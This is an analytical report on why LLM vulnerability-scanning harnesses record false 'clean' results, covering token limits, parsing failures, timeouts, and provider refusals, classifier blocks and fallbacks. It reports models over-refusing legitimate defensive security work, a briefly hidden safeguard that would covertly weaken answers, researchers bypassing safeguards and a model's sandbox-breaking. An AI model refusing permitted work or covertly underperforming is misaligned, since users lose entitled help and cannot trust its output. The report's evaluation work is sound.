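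But the text has no final answer to extract. It loops and breaks off mid-sentence, as it would if the model had run out of tokens, and the same 4B model behaved this way in the Mellum2 tests. An endless loop would also explain why the user got the same result at every limit they tried. The finish reason would have shown whether the model hit the limit, but the user printed only the message, which doesn't include it. Turning off the parser, as the reply suggested, would only have moved the unfinished reasoning into the content field.

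The parser explanation may still be right in other cases, and the finish reason can help to identify them. If the model finished its answer but the answer ended up in the wrong field, the finish reason should be "stop" and the reasoning field should end with a conclusion. If the model ran out of tokens, the finish reason should be "length". A higher token limit fixes only the second problem, and a harness could recover the answer from the reasoning field only in the first case.

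vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, the project's documentation, contains several other details that could catch out a harness:

- The reasoning field used to be called "reasoning_content". A harness that looks for stray answers under the old name will stop finding them after an upgrade.
- vLLM separates the reasoning only if the operator selects a parser when starting the server. Otherwise the reasoning stays in front of the answer, and a harness that expects a bare list of findings can't read it.
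- vLLM recognises an agent's tool calls only in the content field. If an agent writes its request to open the next file inside its reasoning, the server won't pass the request on, and the harness may take the silence for the end of the scan.

vLLM also lets the caller cap the reasoning separately. When the model reaches the cap, the server forces it to end its reasoning and start on the answer. Without this setting, only the general token limit applies.

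### Answers that do not parse

Sometimes the model answers, but the harness can't read the answer. *RealVuln* requires each model to return a JSON list in which every finding has a weakness type, a file, a line number and a severity. One stray comma can make the whole list invalid. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza have GPT-5 repair malformed answers and then discard any findings that still don't fit. This is generous to the models, and an ordinary harness may not do it. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* examined 12 harnesses and found that three treat any reply in an unexpected format as "no vulnerability". Some of their code requires the reply to begin with "TRUE", so if a model replied "Yes, an attacker can overflow this buffer", the harness would record the code as safe.

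A token limit can also cut an answer off partway through. At high effort, OpenRouter allots about 80% of the limit to reasoning, so a limit of 4,096 tokens leaves roughly 820 for the findings. If the model reaches the limit after writing two findings and part of a third, the list has no closing bracket. A strict parser rejects the whole list, including the two complete findings, while a lenient parser keeps those two, but the result doesn't show that the model had more to report.

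Many servers can force a model to produce valid JSON by ruling out any token that would break the format, but this doesn't prevent empty answers. vLLM suspends the rule while the model is reasoning, so if the model never stops reasoning, the rule never applies. The JSON can also be left incomplete if the model reaches the token limit before writing the closing bracket.

### The empty list

When a model finds nothing wrong in a file, the correct JSON answer is an empty list, `[]`. Many harnesses also collect findings in a list that stays empty when a call fails, so later code can't distinguish a failed call from a file where the model found nothing.

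It's easy to accidentally write a harness that reports files as clean when the model call failed. A scan of hundreds of files shouldn't stop because one call failed, so programmers usually catch the error and go on to the next file. If every call fails, the same code reports every file as clean.

Part of this problem is documented in the three harnesses that misread replies, whose code turns an unreadable or cut-off reply into a clean verdict. The idea that a completely failed call can also produce an empty list is an inference from how such programs work, and the study doesn't list it as a cause. But a programmer who hasn't planned for a malformed reply may well not have planned for a missing one.

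The model can also return an empty list without properly analyzing the code. If the harness accepts only a list of findings, the output can't show that the code was incomplete or that the model refused the task, and an empty list is the shortest valid answer. The finish reason would then be "stop" and the JSON would be valid, so the response would contain almost no sign of the failure. Separate fields for the verdict and for whether the model completed the analysis would make room for this information, though the model could still fill them in incorrectly.

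### Code that does not fit

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Some servers reject longer requests with an error. Others cut the input to fit and answer anyway, which is harder to notice because the answer looks normal. If the server cut out the vulnerable function, the model may correctly report that it found nothing in the code it received.

The token counts can show that the prompt was cut. Lifan's response, for example, gives the prompt's length as 10,766 tokens. If a harness sends a file of about 60,000 tokens and the server counts 32,000, the model didn't receive the rest. The harness has to estimate the file's length before sending it, and it can't make this comparison later if it saves only the answer.

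The window also has to hold the output. In a window of 32,768 tokens, 30,000 tokens of code leave 2,768 for the reasoning and the answer, fewer than o4-mini used in Lifan's case. OpenAI returns the same status and reason whether a response fills the context window or reaches the caller's own limit. In the first case, an engineer who sees "max_output_tokens" and raises the limit will get another empty answer, because the code still takes up too much of the window.

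The Berlin researchers point out that graphics card memory limits the context size of self-hosted models. One of the plugins in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* has about 331,000 lines of code, or around 4 million tokens at a dozen tokens per line, which is four times the largest context window of any model in the study. An agent can still work on such a project because it opens only the files it chooses, but a report of no bugs then covers only those files.

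Harnesses also limit how much code the model sees. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* describes one that ranks pieces of code by priority and analyses only a fixed number from the top, and another that, in a fallback mode, fetches only the first 100 changed files of a proposed change. In both, the model answers normally about the code it gets, and the harness doesn't report that it skipped the rest.

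### Time limits and crashed servers

A local model can be so slow that the harness times out before it answers. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports that each call to a local model took roughly 30 to 90 seconds per file. Scanning 224 files with three models took 672 calls and about 11 hours of computing. A harness with a 60-second limit would have cut off many of these calls, and the longest files would have been the most likely to go unexamined because they take the most time.

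Sarkar's client software waited 60 seconds for a response and logged anything slower as a connection failure. DeepSeek V3.1 produced no successful result in 27 logged attempts, and an earlier version of the paper concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, the developer of GLM, were structurally inaccessible. Sarkar has since withdrawn that conclusion and named the 60-second limit as the most likely cause of the failures. In a later test, Nemotron 3 Ultra took 77.7 seconds to return valid JSON, so the original client would have recorded a working model as unreachable. Sarkar couldn't confirm the explanation for DeepSeek V3.1 because the provider had retired that model by then.

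A scan can come back empty because the provider has retired the model. Four of the eight models in Sarkar's main comparison were retired within ten weeks, and the provider answered any further request with an error code and a retirement date. A team that scans its code every night with a hosted open model could lose the model between scans. If the harness ignores errors, the reports would then list no vulnerabilities even though the model had not checked the code.

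A local server that crashes has a similar effect. If the server runs out of memory after 50 of 224 files, the remaining 174 calls fail almost immediately, and the harness finishes seconds later and reports the findings from the first 50. The crash appears in the server's log, but the person who reads the report may never open that log. One harness in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* has a resume option that skips any project that already has a results file, so a partial file from a crashed run could prevent a second attempt.

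The Berlin researchers' automation script detected and recorded timeouts and usage limits, and the researchers later reran the analyses that had hit a usage limit. Checking the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, is simpler but not sufficient. A nonzero code conventionally means failure, but *Beyond F1* keeps valid detections from scanners that returned one, because it doesn't always mean that the analysis failed. A zero isn't reliable either if the harness caught every error.

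### What each failure leaves behind

Most of these failures leave a trace, but usually where the reader of the report doesn't look. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* calls a loss silent unless it shows up in something that reaches the user, such as the report, the comment on a proposed change or the exit status. A line in a log doesn't count. The table applies this distinction to the causes above. The last column describes a harness that reads only the answer text and ignores errors.

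| Cause | What the caller sees | Trace in the logs | What a careless harness records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning used the whole token limit | Empty or missing answer text, no error | Finish reason "length", or status "incomplete"; nearly all output tokens are reasoning tokens | No vulnerabilities |
| Finished answer is in the reasoning field | Missing answer text beside a full reasoning field | Finish reason "stop"; the findings are in the reasoning text | No vulnerabilities |
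| Token limit cut the answer short | A list with no end | Finish reason "length"; some visible output tokens | No vulnerabilities, or only the findings before the cut |
| Answer is in the wrong format | Readable text that the parser rejects | Finish reason "stop"; a parsing error, if the harness logs one | No vulnerabilities |
| Server cut the input to fit | A normal answer, often an empty list | Fewer prompt tokens than the code should take | A clean report on the whole file |
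| Model was slower than the harness's time limit | A timeout or connection error | An error in the harness's log; the server's log may show a call still running | No vulnerabilities in that file |
| Server crashed or provider retired the model | A connection error or an error code | No token counts; many failed calls in quick succession | No vulnerabilities in any remaining file |

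## Refusals, blocked requests and switches to a weaker model

A scan can also return no findings because the model refuses the request or the company hosting the model blocks it. Searching code for vulnerabilities is the first step in both attacking and repairing it, so AI companies train their models to refuse some security requests and use automatic checks to block others.

### Refusals, vague answers, blocks and fallbacks

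An open refusal, in which the model answers that it won't help, is the easiest case to recognise. The harness receives an ordinary completed response, with the refusal in the field where the findings should be.

A model can also decline by answering vaguely, for example by recommending input length checks and library updates without mentioning a single line of the file. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) calls this degraded assistance and counts it as a refusal. Vague answers are hard to classify, because a model that tried to find a flaw and failed may write much the same thing.

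Providers block requests using classifiers outside the model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that watch for harmful requests and outputs. When a classifier flags something, the provider stops the response, either before the model has written anything or partway through. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, has a two-stage check, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The first stage screens the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A classifier then makes the final decision on any traffic that the first stage flagged.

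In a fallback, the provider sends the flagged request to a less capable model. The customer still gets an answer, possibly a good one, but not from the model they chose.

The same request can lead to a block or a refusal. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks GPT-5.5 for a working attack on a publicly known flaw. The customer may be blocked and see a notice that the chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk", or the model may refuse to write the attack and offer defensive help instead, such as a tool that checks for affected versions.

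| Event | What decides it | What the caller gets | Possible with an open model on one's own machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The model's training and instructions | A complete answer that declines the task | Yes |
| Vague answer | The model's training and instructions | A complete answer with little or no analysis | Yes |
| Block | The provider's separate check | A notice or a stop reason, with little or no text | No |
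| Fallback | The provider's check and its routing rules | An answer from a weaker model | No |

When a team runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, no provider can block its requests or reroute them to another model. The model may still refuse some requests, because that behaviour is part of its trained weights. If the team rents the same model from a hosting company, the company can add its own checks.

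A refusal consists of text, so if a self-hosted model returns an empty string, the cause is more likely to be technical, such as a token limit.

### What students' requests showed about older models

Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers, analysed 2,390 requests that students sent to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In the competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a mistake.

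The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. By task, the models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to attack), 34.3% of those about analysing malware, 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities and none of those about reading logs.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But such words predicted refusals poorly. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of attack-related words and claims of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted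 to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones, which is a problem for defenders, who have to discuss attacks to stop them.

The paper found that models refused students more often when they mentioned being authorized (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%). A follow-up test suggested that the mention itself accounts for part of the difference. The researchers suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with people who are trying to trick them. The paper reports the highest refusal rate, 50%, for requests with both an offensive word and a claim of authorization, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests and five refusals.

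Campbell and colleagues found refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, such as statements of inability or warnings about misuse. This works well for open refusals, but it will miss a vague answer that contains none of the phrases and may count a useful answer that includes a warning. The 12.2% could therefore be too high or too low.

All three models date from 2024, so the study is not a guide to current models. It also covers questions that people typed during a competition, whereas a scanner sends the same instruction with every file. If that instruction triggers a refusal, the model will probably refuse most of the scan.

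### Eight refusals out of nine

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, compares how well models find real bugs. In May 2026, the blogger asked the command-line version of Google's Antigravity, a coding agent that uses Gemini models, to review nine source files. It refused eight of them, replying, "I cannot fulfill your request to analyze the specified code file". Milder wording made no difference.

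The blogger then paid for direct access to Gemini through Google's programming interface and ran the tests there. So the refusals probably came from something in the Antigravity product, such as its built-in instructions or an extra check, and are weak evidence about Gemini's ability. A published refusal rate applies to a model in a particular product, so a team that uses the same model through a different product or interface may see a very different rate.

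A scanner built on Google's tool that month would have returned almost nothing. This is based on one person's test with one attempt per file, and Google may have changed the tool since.

### Anthropic's rules for security work

Anthropic's Mythos and Fable share one underlying model. Mythos is for vetted organisations, and Fable is the public version with stricter safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to distinguish.

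| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized simulated attacks), building exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow in general, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
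| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, reading logs, responding to an incident | Allow, apart from mistakes |

"Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. Searching for vulnerabilities appears in two rows, and which one applies depends on how hard the flaw is to find, which nobody knows before the scan. A check on the model's output could judge the difficulty once the model has described the flaw, but it would then be most likely to block answers about unusually well-hidden bugs, the kind a team would pay for a frontier model to find.

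Anthropic has since loosened this rule. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, states that customers may use the model to identify vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and the scanning of binaries (compiled programs) still go to an Opus model. Similar rules apply to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists source code scanning as permitted, and exploits, penetration testing and binary scanning as uses that may trigger a switch.

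Fable 5.2 followed in November. Its classifiers block high-risk tasks such as penetration testing and exploit generation, and Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Anthropic's written rule should therefore permit an ordinary source-code scan on all of its newest public models, but its classifiers, which only estimate whether a request is allowed, probably still stop some scans. The company's own descriptions don't quite agree. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) says that the safeguards on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 "block most cyber work". The help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 says that the models can assist with routine security tasks but that users should expect high fallback rates.

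### What happens to a flagged scan

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Nearly all the text a scanner reads is of this kind. A project that contains a test with an attack string, or a malware sample for its own detector, could trigger a block even if the scan request is harmless.

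Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, rerun a flagged request on a weaker model by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the response names the model that answered. The conversation then stays with that model unless someone switches it back. If the check flags the fortieth file in a Claude Code session, the weaker model, Opus 4.8, will by default review that file and all the later ones.

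Switching to a weaker model can greatly affect the results. In Semgrep's August test on missing permission checks, Claude Opus 5 found about four times as many flaws as Opus 4.8. A report that mixes answers from two such models is hard to interpret unless it records which model reviewed which file. Anthropic's published benchmark scores for Fable 5.1 also mix two models, because Opus 4.8 completed most of the cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards interrupted. Anthropic says this probably lowered the scores.

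Customers who use the API, as most scanners do, get no fallback unless they set one up. A blocked request returns HTTP status 200, which normally signals success, along with a stop reason. A harness that treats status 200 as a finished scan and never reads the stop reason will record a block as a clean report. If the block comes partway through an answer, the harness may have the first few findings, with only the stop reason to show that the answer is incomplete.

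### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

Anthropic at first chose not to supply a notice or a stop reason for one type of request. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, described a safeguard in which the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness on them without telling the user.

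After an outcry, Anthropic had dropped the secrecy by 11 June. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company as saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic explained that it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so making it robust enough takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

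The hidden safeguards applied to AI development. Those for cybersecurity and biology were already visible, and Anthropic said flagged AI-development requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 in the same way. The episode is therefore not evidence that Anthropic secretly weakened vulnerability scans.

It does show that a provider can deliberately produce the vague kind of refusal. Under the original policy, the answer would have looked normal, and nothing in the text or accompanying fields would have shown that the model's help was being limited. A customer could have noticed only by comparing the answers with what the model could do elsewhere.

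### OpenAI's rerouting and the two layers of refusal

OpenAI had been rerouting requests since February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated monitors to look for signs of suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledged that both measures might affect developers doing legitimate security work while it adjusted them.

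When the monitors flagged a request to GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.2 answered it instead. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a personal blog post about OpenAI's coding agent, says users could see the switch from a notice in the tool and from the model field in the response logs. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests until the user resolved the matter. A nightly scan could then run on the weaker model for days, even if most of its files were harmless.

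The post also collects complaints from users whose work had nothing to do with attacks. In April 2026, one reported being flagged while tidying up the user interface of their own program. Others had been writing login code, reading network messages or writing security tests. These are only the cases people chose to report, so they don't show how often this happens. But many serious vulnerabilities occur in login and network code, so a check that tends to flag such code would weaken a scan where it matters most.

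The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports figures that OpenAI published in August, which show the effects of the two layers separately. They give the share of requests that a model completes in categories such as building exploit chains, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges.

| Model and type of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
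| GPT-5.6 Sol, vetted access with the separate cybersecurity checks removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

When OpenAI removed the separate checks, the model completed only half a percentage point more of the requests, so the model's own training must account for nearly all the refusals on these tasks. Customers can therefore still get refusals without any provider checks, as can people running open models at home. The jump to 95% mostly reflects greater willingness, but some of it may be added skill, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for exploit work.

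These categories are all offensive, and the figures don't measure how often Sol refuses to review source code. OpenAI recommends the vetted version of Sol for finding vulnerabilities and reviewing code. A model that refuses less isn't automatically a better scanner. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed write-ups.

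### How often the checks interrupt people

SecurityWeek reported early data suggesting that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback. That average includes sessions unrelated to security. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a post on the cloud storage company Box's blog, objects that security teams are not a representative sample of sessions. Box also cites Anthropic's own tests of offensive skill, in which Mythos 5 succeeded on 88.4% of a set of tasks on Firefox vulnerabilities, while Fable 5, the same model with safeguards, scored 0.0.

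Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that during his first tests, Fable 5 sent routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July list classes incident response as benign, so at least some of those switches were errors by the company's definition.

The rate probably rose before it fell. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

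Anthropic then reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session for Fable 5.1, and Pogorelec reports a further drop of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks for Fable 5.2 in early testing. If both figures applied to the same usage, about 16% of the Fable 5 level would remain, but this is only a rough estimate because the second figure also covers Anthropic's other apps. Part of the first drop came from the rule change, because blocking requests to find vulnerabilities used to count as correct and these requests are now allowed.

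A scanning team can't tell from either percentage what share of its files the check will stop. Anthropic reports how much the rate changed, not the rate itself, and it doesn't report source-code scans separately. The team can measure its own share by counting the stop reasons in its logs.

### Whether the safeguards are worth their cost

Providers defend these restrictions by pointing out that a request doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in a repair or an attack. The provider can't verify that the code belongs to the user, since an attacker can paste in anyone's open-source code and send the same request. Anthropic adds that Mythos 5 is unusually attractive to criminals because it finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

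Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5's is larger than that of any earlier release. The margin also limits the damage when somebody gets past the classifier, because a small breach usually exposes only borderline behaviour that does little harm.

Defenders answer that these restrictions mainly hurt them. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can choose models that weren't trained to refuse, or remove that training, while companies tend to use approved products with all their restrictions. When the US restricted Fable 5, around 100 security researchers argued in an open letter that the ban took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk, according to The Next Web.

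Anthropic accepts the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. It wants to withhold only the extra ability that attackers can't get elsewhere, so how much a block protects anyone depends on what other models can do.

In the Amazon case, Fable 5 added no ability. Anthropic found that three weaker models (Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8) were also able to spot these flaws, so blocking Fable 5 on them inconvenienced defenders somewhat without hindering attackers much. For harder bugs, Anthropic's evidence suggests that a stronger model does add ability. Pogorelec reports its statement that, in an unnamed security firm's tests, every other frontier model had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Free access to Mythos 5.2 would therefore help both criminals and defenders.

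The advantage is temporary because open models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by months rather than years, and no provider can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Blocking requests to a frontier model mostly gives defenders time to find and fix the same bugs. This helps only if enough defenders have access to the model in the meantime.

### Access for vetted defenders

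Both companies try to solve this by checking who the customer is. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot in February 2026, and by May it had three levels. Ordinary customers get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer classifier refusals for work such as code review, sorting vulnerability reports and malware analysis. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and other specialised work.

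By August OpenAI was giving vetted users access to its models through a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate cybersecurity checks, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for cybersecurity. Members must verify their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal attestations, and since September every individual account has needed a hardware security key. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares its model with one called GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI seems to have kept making cybersecurity models.

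Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October and covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Enterprise plan customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining, through Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security. This is a reasonable compromise on safety grounds because Anthropic controls how the product uses the model. It also means Anthropic restricts some customers' use of the model while selling them a scanner that uses it.

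Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power for AI companies, which now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Large security firms have an advantage in getting approved. A small company or volunteer open-source maintainer may find it easier to use a cheap open model that needs no approval, and accept that it will miss more bugs.

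Vetted access also makes published results harder to apply to ordinary customers. OpenAI names Snyk and Semgrep among its security partners, so their tests may run into fewer refusals than an ordinary customer's would. Anthropic's highest recall figures come from models without the public safeguards. On its test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 with safeguards disabled rediscovered 81.3%. Anthropic's comparison includes no figure on that test for Fable 5.2 or for Opus 5.5 with safeguards on, the versions most customers can buy.

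## Telling a refusal from a lack of ability, and scoring runs with no answer

Suppose a scanner makes one pass over a file with a known vulnerability, and the report doesn't mention it. There are five possible explanations:

1. The model declined the task, openly or by answering vaguely.
2. The provider intervened, by blocking the request or passing it to a weaker model.
3. The call failed for a technical reason, such as a token limit or a crashed server.
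4. The model examined the code but isn't able to recognise this bug.
5. The model can recognise the bug but missed it on this pass.

The remedy depends on the cause. More passes help when the model missed a bug by chance, but not when it can't recognise the bug. A higher token limit fixes some failed calls, and vetted access can lift a provider's block. Two causes can also apply at once, for instance when the provider passes the file to a weaker model, which then misses the bug.

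In published tests, researchers use four kinds of evidence to tell a refusal from a lack of ability. They check the status fields and the name of the model that answered, repeat the run, show the model the bug directly, or compare the same model under ordinary and vetted access.

### Status fields and the name of the model

Status fields identify most failed and blocked calls, because a token limit and a provider's filter produce different finish reasons. They are less useful for identifying refusals. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 AI agent runs against the same test system, describes an automatic label for refusals and its weaknesses.

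The study's software labels a Google or OpenAI response a refusal when it has a safety or content-filter reason, or when OpenAI's refusal field contains any text. The label covers both blocks by the provider's filter and refusals by the model itself. For Anthropic's models, the software labels every response with an error status a refusal, except rate limits, which it retries. An overloaded server also returns an error, so the researchers had to separate those cases from real refusals afterwards. The rule would also miss blocked responses from Anthropic's newer models, because these have a success status.

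The software also looked for a marker that a model could write to report its own refusal, but no model wrote it in any of the 400 runs. This is weak evidence that no model refused, because the software would have classed a refusal written in ordinary prose as "unknown". The study counts a run of three or fewer steps as giving up, but an agent might stop that early because it was reluctant, was stuck, or wrongly believed it had finished.

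For every HoF-Bench call, Simecek and colleagues saved the name of the model they requested and the name of the model that answered. A mismatch can reveal a fallback to another model, but it isn't proof, since providers often return a longer, dated name for the same model.

Published results can also name the wrong model. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on flaws that Anthropic had credited to Mythos. They report one success in 18 attempts for Claude Opus 4.7, but their description of the method gives the identifier claude-opus-4-20250514, which belongs to Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. If the identifier is right, the low score belongs to a model that was about a year old, and the paper contains no evidence about Opus 4.7.

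David and Gervais's harness handles clean reports well. It asks the model to submit a structured finding that includes a flag for "no finding", so the harness can tell an explicit clean report from no answer.

No status field can separate a lack of ability from a chance miss. Both produce complete, successful responses, and so does an open refusal.

### Repeated runs

A model that reports a bug in one run out of several is able to find it, so its failures in the other runs must have another cause. Semgrep repeated its benchmark of missing permission checks five times for *Grounded or Gamed?*. In a single scan, every model except Semgrep's own product found about 15% of the flaws. Open models had the highest coverage, at 19% to 26%. Coverage appears to mean the share of flaws that a model found in at least one run.

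The extra bugs the open models caught turned up in only one or two of the five runs. Semgrep calls them low-confidence hunches, and they are weaker evidence of ability than findings that recur. But Semgrep also altered the code automatically to test whether the models were only recognising familiar snippets, and found no sign that they were, so the hits probably weren't just luck.

David and Gervais gave each model three attempts at each of six flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and the multimedia library FFmpeg. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and one FFmpeg flaw in two, so its one miss on that FFmpeg flaw was probably due to chance. It never found the other four flaws in the attempts aimed at them, but three failures on each are too few to show that it can't.

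Kimi K2 found none of the targets in 18 attempts, but it submitted 21 candidate findings, more than either of the other models. It was evidently not refusing, and its calls were getting through. The remaining explanations are a lack of ability and bad luck, and bad luck is unlikely to explain all 18 failures.

Repeating a question can also show whether blank answers are random. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, records 41 blank answers among 4,012, including seven from GPT-OSS 120B and six from Claude Fable 5. The records list three attempts at each question that Fable left blank. In a second experiment with about nine versions of each question, every version failed for Fable on three questions and for a reasoning model in the Ministral family on 23.

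Random network faults are unlikely to affect all nine versions of the same question, so something about those questions must have caused the failures. They could have triggered a safety check, endless reasoning or a software fault. The researchers write that they can tell from their records of the original blanks what was missing, but not fully why.

### Showing the model the bug

For *Will It Mythos?*, a test on the blog *I've done some things*, the blogger collected nine real bugs that Anthropic credits to Mythos, each in the code as it stood before the fix. Before using the bugs, the blogger checked that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify each one when pointed straight at the flaw. According to the blogger, several models can identify all nine when told what to look for.

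In the test, each model got one run per bug. It was told only which file to examine, but could open the project's other files. All the models did worse than the blogger had expected. Since the bugs are recognisable, most of the difficulty must have been in noticing them without help.

This check covers only "several models" in the test, so a miss by one of the others could still be a lack of ability. A model may also agree too readily when somebody points at a flaw. In AISLE's tests, GPT-OSS 20B recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, but also reported it every time in the corrected function. And a model might explain a flaw the user has named but refuse to search a file for flaws, so a correct explanation doesn't rule out a refusal in the scan.

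Failure on a pointed question is more informative, provided the model answered. In Semgrep's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw in the isolated OpenBSD function eight times, and none of those misses was an empty answer or a refusal. This is good evidence that the model couldn't recognise the flaw, at least with that prompt.

David and Gervais told each model only which file contained the flaw, and the three models together found the target in 6 of 54 attempts. Failing to open the right file can't explain the other 48. David and Gervais list several remaining causes, including not covering the whole file, failing to work out which rule the code breaks, pursuing the wrong suspected flaw and running out of budget. Most often the models committed early to a plausible problem elsewhere in the file. A "lack of ability" can therefore be any of several weaknesses, and a better harness might make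 up for some of them.

In one attempt, GPT-5.5 missed its target but reported another real bug from the researchers' list in the same file. David and Gervais counted the attempt as a failure and recorded the find separately. Without that separate record, it would have looked as if the model had found no real bug.

### Ordinary and vetted access

Some providers run the same model with and without their separate safety checks, and give vetted users the version without them. If a result changes when the checks are removed, the checks caused the original result. If it doesn't, the model may have refused because of its training, or it may have lacked the ability.

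Anthropic's test on Firefox vulnerabilities is the clearest example of safeguards determining a score. The public version of the model scored zero, and someone who saw only that result might have concluded that the model was useless for security work.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show the opposite pattern, since vetted access barely changed the share of requests the model completed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, OpenAI said Sol still refuses some requests that are highly useful to both attackers and defenders, even without the added guardrails.

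To remove the trained refusals as well, a tester needs a model trained differently, which can also change its ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less than Sol, but The Next Web reported that it is worse at finding vulnerabilities. Comparing their results on a scanning task would therefore not separate the effect of refusals from the effect of ability.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* uses a measure called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which it describes as how often a model will respond to such requests. The rate measures willingness, so a model could complete every request and still get many of them wrong, just as a scanner that never refuses can miss most of the bugs.

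### A vague answer

A model may reply to a scan with general advice on input checking and not mention the vulnerable function. The response ends normally, and no field marks it as a refusal. If the model names the flaw on the next run, it has the ability, but the vague answer could still have been either a refusal or a poor attempt. Comparing the model with a less restricted version would give the most direct evidence, but most testers don't have access to one.

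Studies differ on what they count as a refusal. Campbell and colleagues, who studied students' requests at a cyber defence competition, sorted refusals into three types: flat denials, denials with an explanation or a suggestion to consult a professional, and generic guidance without usable detail. Their 12.2% refusal rate combines all three, so it doesn't show how many refusals were only generic guidance.

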